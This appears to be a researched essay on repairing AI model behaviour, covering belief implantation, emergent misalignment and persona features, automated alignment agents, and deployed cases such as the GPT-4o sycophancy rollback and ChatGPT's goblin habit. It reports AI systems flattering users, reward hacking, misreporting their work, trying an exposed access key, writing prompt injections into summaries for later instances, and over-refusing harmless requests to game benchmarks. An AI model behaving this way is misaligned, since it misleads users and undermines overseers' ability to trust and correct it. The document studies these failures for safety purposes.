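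Slocum and colleagues also checked the model's activations for signs of disbelief. They trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. It classed most of the claims as true, whether they came from a system prompt or from documents. The model had abandoned the prompted claims when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief.

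A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together, plus 20 facts that the researchers left alone. They trained a classifier on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The classifier recognised most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Its successes do not necessarily show that the model treats those claims as false, because the classifier may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style. Those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

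### Claims that clash with general knowledge

The egregious claims held up worst in every kind of test. A model trained to accept the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The new claim had evidently not replaced the old knowledge, and which one the model used depended on the form of the question.

The likely reason is that much other knowledge depends on the true law. A false report about a golfer conflicts with a few news stories, whereas an inverse-cube law conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits, tides, spacecraft and school physics, and 40,000 documents cannot change all of that. This is some of the more direct evidence that the breadth of pretraining matters for repair, because a model can recover a fact in many ways if many kinds of text support it. But such facts also appear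 more often, and the four categories do not separate the effect of variety from that of frequency.

Developers usually want to replace a falsehood with a truth, which should be easier than the reverse because the rest of the model's knowledge is consistent with the correction. The difficult cases would be popular misconceptions that appear in many forms in the pretraining text. For those, training on varied documents may help, since Slocum and colleagues found that it produced deeper beliefs than training on paraphrases of the same description. They also found that the method worked as well or better in larger models.

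### How a narrow lesson becomes a broad habit

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions they selected, and 6% on a set of 48 they fixed in advance.

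The training examples changed something that the model uses across many subjects. If a small correction also changes a general disposition, it could fix far more than its examples cover, or do harm in areas the developer didn't think to check.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for that disposition. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, produced broad misalignment, while good advice on the same subjects did not. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini, even though the only signal was a score for each answer. They suggest that a signal with so little information could work because the model already represents the bad character and training only has to strengthen it.

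To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. They narrowed the 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona, responds mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

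Their explanation starts with pretraining, where a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Fine-tuning on bad advice then favours any change that makes bad advice more likely. One such change is to strengthen a character who would give bad advice, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

### Reversing the change

Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it again on correct examples. After 35 steps with four examples each, secure code had reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, which reflected a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. They report using 120 examples, but 35 steps of four would be 140, and their summary table lists 200. By any of these counts, the correction took at most about 3% as many examples as the original training on insecure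 code.

The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests, where some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Examples from a different subject had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, but they did less than examples from the original subject to undo the insecure coding itself.

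Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to correct. The kind they studied came from briefly fine-tuning a model that already behaved well, so the model had a nearby state to return to. Huang and colleagues found that open models recovered just as quickly, but also relapsed as quickly when the bad training resumed. A model that had learned a failure during pretraining, from many kinds of text, would have no such nearby state to return to.

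The feature may be more useful for diagnosis. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, while their misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer who monitored such features could notice a problem before it affected the answers. But the researchers already knew what kind of failure to look for, which makes the search much easier.

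### Preventing the habit and editing it afterwards

Nadaf tested whether Qwen 2.5 14B has the disposition before the bad fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code, and kept the four main directions of difference for each. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. Together they define what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

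Removing a subspace from an activation h is a simple calculation. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the new activation is

h′ = h − UUᵀh.

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Nadaf made this change every time the model processed text during fine-tuning on bad advice, so the model had to learn without the removed directions. The table compares each intervention with its own baseline.

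| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona subspace from the activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Block weight updates along the persona subspace | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add the persona subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning | 0.0% | 45.4% |

The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and its score for giving bad advice in the training subject fell from 90% to zero. Nadaf notes that both results depend on the same judge's ratings, so a general improvement in the answers would lower both. Giving reckless advice on one subject may also be part of the same disposition as the broader bad behaviour, in which case no method could remove one and keep the other. The experiment therefore shows that the subspace is needed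 for the bad training to take effect, but not that a developer can teach a narrow skill and block only its side effects.

Removing the subspace after fine-tuning, while the model was writing its answers, eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three permanent edits to the weights, and all of them failed:

- An attempt to separate the general disposition from the ability to portray a bad adviser reduced the second more than the first.
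- Subtracting the persona component from the weight changes made by fine-tuning had no useful effect. This component was only 0.3% of the total change.
- Removing the subspace from the weights that write into it left the disposition easy to revive. When Nadaf added the persona directions back in increasing amounts, the edited model began to misbehave at the same dose as the unedited one.

These edits may have failed because of the choice of weights rather than a limit of editing in general. All three used the same rough translation from activations to weights, and the result hardly overlaps with the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model. Nadaf identified those directions and constrained them during training, but did not edit them afterwards.

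OpenAI repaired GPT-4o with about a hundred examples, while calculated edits did not repair Qwen. Fine-tuning finds a useful change by following the loss, so the developer doesn't need to know the right weights beforehand, as an edit requires. However, the models and questions differed, and the repaired GPT-4o was not given Nadaf's test of how easily the behaviour comes back. Passing that test would be stronger evidence that the behaviour had been removed than a low misalignment score.

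Trying to prevent misalignment during fine-tuning can make it worse. Nadaf cites an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in which pushing the activations away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, instead of removing the direction, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Training may have compensated for the constant push and so strengthened the disposition.

### Tracing the features to pretraining text

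If pretraining creates these characters, a developer might hope to remove the documents responsible. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such documents in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They induced emergent misalignment in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and identified features that controlled it. Strengthening one feature in an aligned version of Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad fine-tuning. In other tests, steering lowered the rate in misaligned models to about 1%. But the features best at causing misalignment were not always good at suppressing it.

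They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features. Villains, domination and harmful uses of power came up repeatedly in the top documents. The documents came from a different, open collection because the models' developers have not published their pretraining data. The ranking shows what kind of text activates the features, but cannot prove that such text created them.

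Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the subject matter alone does not explain the misalignment, and that either the question-and-answer form or the style of machine-written text must contribute.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first of these explanations. The researchers fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The worst-rated answers produced broad misalignment, so the effect does not require machine-written text. The best-rated answers also produced some misalignment, though less. Wang and colleagues also saw mild misalignment and incoherence after fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmless human writing, so part of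 the effect may come from fine-tuning generally weakening the earlier post-training.

These experiments don't strongly support filtering out stories about villains. The documents are varied and have legitimate uses, and neither group pretrained a model without them. Tice and colleagues did add documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining text, but these did not prevent emergent misalignment.

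### Model size and the length of fine-tuning

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested whether larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment. The study fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o and of each of 12 open models on insecure code, and a second copy of each on secure code. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model rated the results from 0 to 10. The difference between the two copies' ratings measures emergent misalignment separately from the general effect of fine-tuning on code.

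Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation. Only two of the open models, Qwen3 235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1, showed the effect in both training runs.

This correlation depends on only four models, those above about 200 billion parameters. Two of them are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same pretraining, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. The models also differed in learning rate and in how well they behaved at the start, and better-behaved models deteriorated more. The correlation is a reason for caution with large models, but it does not establish a size threshold.

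Smaller models can also become misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and the correlation between misalignment and model size rose to 0.90. Vetter and colleagues trained models with at most 27 billion parameters on bad medical, legal and security advice, and these gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Both tasks affected larger models more, but whether smaller models became misaligned at all depended on the task.

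This trend contrasts with the one for forgetting, in which larger models lost less of their pretraining knowledge. Both could be true, since a large model may have more capacity to keep old facts and also be better at connecting a narrow lesson to a general character. If so, a developer correcting a large model would need to worry less about lost knowledge and more about changes in how the model behaves in other situations.

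Stopping fine-tuning early is a simple precaution against misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and looked for the last one before misalignment appeared. In the seven affected runs on insecure code, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by that checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of it by step 8 of 40. They had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

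Stopping training early worked much less well for medical advice, because misalignment appeared so soon that no checkpoint avoided it while keeping 90% of the task performance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave a clearly better-behaved model at the same training loss. A trained behaviour is easiest to keep from spreading when it is very different from the behaviour the developer wants to protect.

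### Automated repair of ten measured failures

AI agents can now search for ways to correct a model's behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten failures in small open models.

| Failure | Behaviour to correct | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5 2B |
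| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in documents or tool output | Qwen3.5 2B |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5 2B |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Phi-4-mini |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful action for needless advantage | Llama 3.2 3B |
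| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support | Llama 3.2 3B |
| Deception | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | Gemma 2 2B |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo 3 7B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo 3 7B |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU and could not use answers from a stronger model. For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

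(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0, so it scores 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if performance on any benchmark fails to improve.

The best methods improved results for all ten failures on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also did better in nearly all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns and another judges the result. They beat the proposals of 28 human researchers on all seven failures that the humans attempted. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent team's winning method was the best of about 150 attempts.

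The winning method for deception trained the model on pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. The method changed only the attention weights, not the feed-forward blocks, where editing research places much of factual recall. It used at most 2,600 examples and closed 82% of the gap. Anthropic's summary gives 85%, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

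Sycophancy was harder to correct, and the best method closed only 26% of the gap. It steered the model's activations away from sycophancy, then trained the model to give the resulting answers without the steering. When Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best result was 6%, regardless of how the agents chose their data. Allowing one extra loss term, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy, raised this to 19%. Nearly all the agents' methods for power seeking used preference training, while those for jailbreaks combined safety examples with a direct edit to the direction in the activations that controls refusal.

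### The side damage

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced scores on general knowledge (MMLU), arithmetic (GSM8K) or following precise instructions (IFEval). Knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten repaired models, and arithmetic scores did so in seven, although the repair for reward hacking lowered arithmetic by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten models, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them.

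Each of these drops was small enough to pass the test, which used only 200 questions, so a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points could go undetected. But scores fell in all ten cases, and the chance of that would be about one in 1,024 if the repairs had no real effect on instruction following. The results are not fully independent, because the benchmark questions were the same each time, but the pattern strongly suggests real side damage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged. They also did not test whether the repairs last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

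In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the repaired model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The unfinished version had already received some training on good behaviour, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

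### Failures without a benchmark

An earlier version of the paper had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Researchers had already noticed each failure, defined it and built several ways to measure it before the agents started, and this may be the most laborious part of a repair. Chen and colleagues also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered.

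Developers can characterise a failure well only if they can measure it in several independent ways and can also detect the opposite error. When a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% and −12% on two others. Three teams that each worked from a single jailbreak benchmark achieved almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they had not seen. Many of their highest-scoring methods simply made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

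With those measurements in place, the search is cheap. At the reported $4 an hour for each agent, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs would add about $150 at $2 per GPU-hour. A new habit such as ChatGPT's talk of goblins has no benchmarks, so someone would first have to notice it and decide how much is too much. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a gap in their approach and suggest that models could help predict them or write the tests.

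Other failures are hard to measure even after people have described them, because nobody can reliably tell a good result from a bad one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents detect. A developer could then release a model, wrongly believing that the repair had worked. Adding more agents would not help, because they would all search for the repair that best satisfies the same faulty test.

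## Repairs in deployed systems

In November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT‑5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words. OpenAI later reported that the check found a 175% rise in the use of "goblin" and a 52% rise in "gremlin". The company found the cause only after the launch of GPT‑5.4, a few months later.

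### How the goblins spread

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

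The prompt explained only part of this, because it asked for playfulness and never mentioned creatures. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without the creature words that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. It gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the audited datasets, though this figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

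The training program applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A habit can spread like this and still be far more common where it began. For example, if the rate with the prompt had risen from 1% of answers to 5%, a rate of 0.02% without it would have risen to about 0.1%.

Reusing model-written text probably spread the goblins further. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, the model mentioned goblins more often, and later training then taught it to imitate those answers. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls,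 ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI does not report training a model without the examples it found, so it is unknown how much reusing the text contributed.

The model must have learned the word "goblin" in pretraining, but the habit came from a reward in post-training. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether broad pretraining makes a model harder to correct.

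### Why GPT‑5.5 got an instruction

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT‑5.4 Thinking dropped. Nerdy had produced two thirds of these mentions, so retiring it could remove most of them without changing any weights. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out examples that contained them.

GPT‑5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT‑5.4 did, so the habit was now in the weights. Employees who tried the model in Codex noticed immediately. OpenAI chose the easiest available repair and added a line to the standing instructions that Codex gives the model. Gizmodo reports that the line appeared twice in the prompt.

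The better fixes came too late for GPT‑5.5. OpenAI could still have fine-tuned the model again, and it does not explain why it didn't. A likely reason is that new weights need new tests, which is a lot of work to remove a harmless tic. OpenAI even published a command that deletes the goblin lines from a user's copy of the instructions and starts Codex without them.

OpenAI's chart shows that weekly mentions dropped after the company retired the personality. The account has no similar comparison for the two repairs aimed at the cause, removing the reward and filtering the data.

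### A laboratory version of the habit

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how far such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned 120 copies of Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, each under one of 15 system prompts and on one of four behaviours, such as using the word "goblin" in every answer. They then tested each copy under all the prompts. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others. For example, a model that uses "goblin" in 95% of answers under its training prompt and 15% elsewhere has a narrowness of 80 points.

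Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, but those learned under some other prompts spread little. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes this persona affects its behaviour everywhere. To test this, they ran 10,000 web passages through each model before fine-tuning and measured how far each prompt moved the average activations from those under the default prompt. The further a prompt moved the activations, the narrower the habit learned under it tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

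A prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should then have largely confined mentions of goblins to the responses that used it. By a measure based on subtraction it did, because the rate in other settings was much lower. But those settings produced 97.5% of ChatGPT's responses, so even a very low rate there accounted for a third of all mentions.

Earlier training also affects narrowness. When the researchers taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt and then again under another prompt, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. This drop was almost guaranteed, because the first stage had already taught the habit under the default prompt. In a better test, they changed the persona without teaching the behaviour, by training a model under a playful prompt to reproduce its own default answers to ordinary web text before teaching it a new habit. Narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins and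 from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy.

Distance from the default persona cannot fully explain the effect, though. In a comparison run that matched two other prompts to each other, the distance hardly changed (from 0.0221 to 0.0211), but narrowness for sycophancy still fell to 16.9. Some of the effect apparently comes from extra training of any kind.

The researchers also tried to confine a habit by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, this cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The penalty can be applied without specifying the failure, so it might also work against habits that nobody has noticed yet. However, their models are small and learned to say "goblin" from direct examples, whereas OpenAI's model learned it from a reward for something else.

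### Withdrawing the GPT‑4o update

OpenAI took months to trace the goblins but only days to remove the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

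OpenAI could act quickly because each update to GPT‑4o is a new round of post-training, and it had made five major ones since May 2024. The version before the faulty update still existed, and its faults were familiar because hundreds of millions of people had been using it until that week. OpenAI could not get rid of the goblins by reverting to the previous model, because every model back to at least GPT‑5.1 had them to some degree. Going back far enough would have meant losing several generations of improvement.

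Reverting also works before anyone knows the cause of a problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term user feedback. A fuller account three days later describes several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. By the time it was published, users already had the old model back, without whatever was good in the update.

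The failure was hard to catch beforehand because the model scored well on standard tests and users liked it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their reactions. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although the company's own rules for model behaviour forbid it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the test scores and user reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

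It is also unclear how much each repair achieved. OpenAI says it intended the new prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly, but the company began replacing the weights the next day. Fortune describes an outsider's comparison of leaked system prompts, which suggested the original wording could have encouraged the flattery. Testing the faulty weights under both prompts would have separated the prompt's effect from that of the weights, but neither of OpenAI's accounts includes such a test.

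### Models held back and failures disclosed

After the reversal, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. Consistent with that promise, it cancelled the October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Pearl (2026), *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but worse at reporting honestly what it had done and at asking the user's permission before continuing with tasks. Cancelling a release protects users from such faults, but the developer still has to repair the model or train another.

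Outsiders know about these cases because OpenAI chose to describe them or because users had already noticed them. The same month, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and said it would publish such reports sooner, whether or not it had explained or fixed the behaviour. They include a made-up citation and an attempt to use an exposed access key (Pearl, 2026, *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*). In another incident, an unreleased model summarised its work so that a later instance could continue it, and in 27 cases it wrote what amounted to prompt injections into the summary.

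Earlier reports tended to cover failures that the company had already dealt with. The goblin account came out after OpenAI had found the cause and changed its training. A failure that a developer fixed quietly, or tried to fix and could not, is much less likely to lead to an article. The published cases therefore show which constraints developers face, such as a model already in training or a cause that takes months to find, but not how often developers use each repair or how often it works.

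### The label that Google Photos blocked

Journalists independently followed one repair for eight years. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which labels the contents of users' pictures, had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, stopped using the label and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

The block was still there when WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app with 40,000 images. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. "Baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) searched a smaller collection that included baboons and orangutans, and the app found neither, so the block had apparently grown.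 A Google spokesman said that the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm.

The software could probably still recognize the animals. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a newer image tool, it did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas as visual matches. The block suppressed a word without changing the underlying classifier, much as the Codex instruction did. The block did more harm than the instruction, because users could no longer search for their own photographs of apes.

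Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the training images had included too few photographs of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. The failure came from narrow training data, and the obvious repair is to add the missing images. Google says it has since diversified its image collections. But the system is an image sorter, not a language model, and the case does not show whether broader data would have made a later correction harder.

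The block remained after the data had improved. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple, whose app had a similar gap, could now distinguish people from apes but feared the damage to their reputations if the software failed again. Ruling out another failure would be very hard. If a system makes no mistakes on n test photos, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion suitable photos. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident and supported removing the label, noted that with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will come to light.

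### Errors that remain on easy questions

Most failures are less offensive than that one, but testers can miss an occasional error just as easily if they ask each question only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 current models answer questions that most people find easy. Examples include counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

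The researchers at Google started from failures that people had shared on social media after new models came out. They sorted these by basic skill and wrote new questions for each skill, so that models could not have seen the answers. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then developed each question they kept into a family of four close variants. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families.

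On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Random errors would explain part of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The same five models reached 100% when one success within a family was enough, so they could do every kind of task in the test at least some of the time, but not consistently.

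A developer who tries to repair one of these failures and then asks the question once will therefore probably see a correct answer, even if the repair did nothing. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text, so it is not an easy fix for many of the remaining failures.

The scores are not error rates for everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that some model had failed. The test also does not compare any model before and after a repair. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the test over the previous six months, which could come from corrections aimed at such errors or from generally better models. Google has published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to raise their scores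 by training on the answers. It is also asking the public for more questions that models still get wrong.
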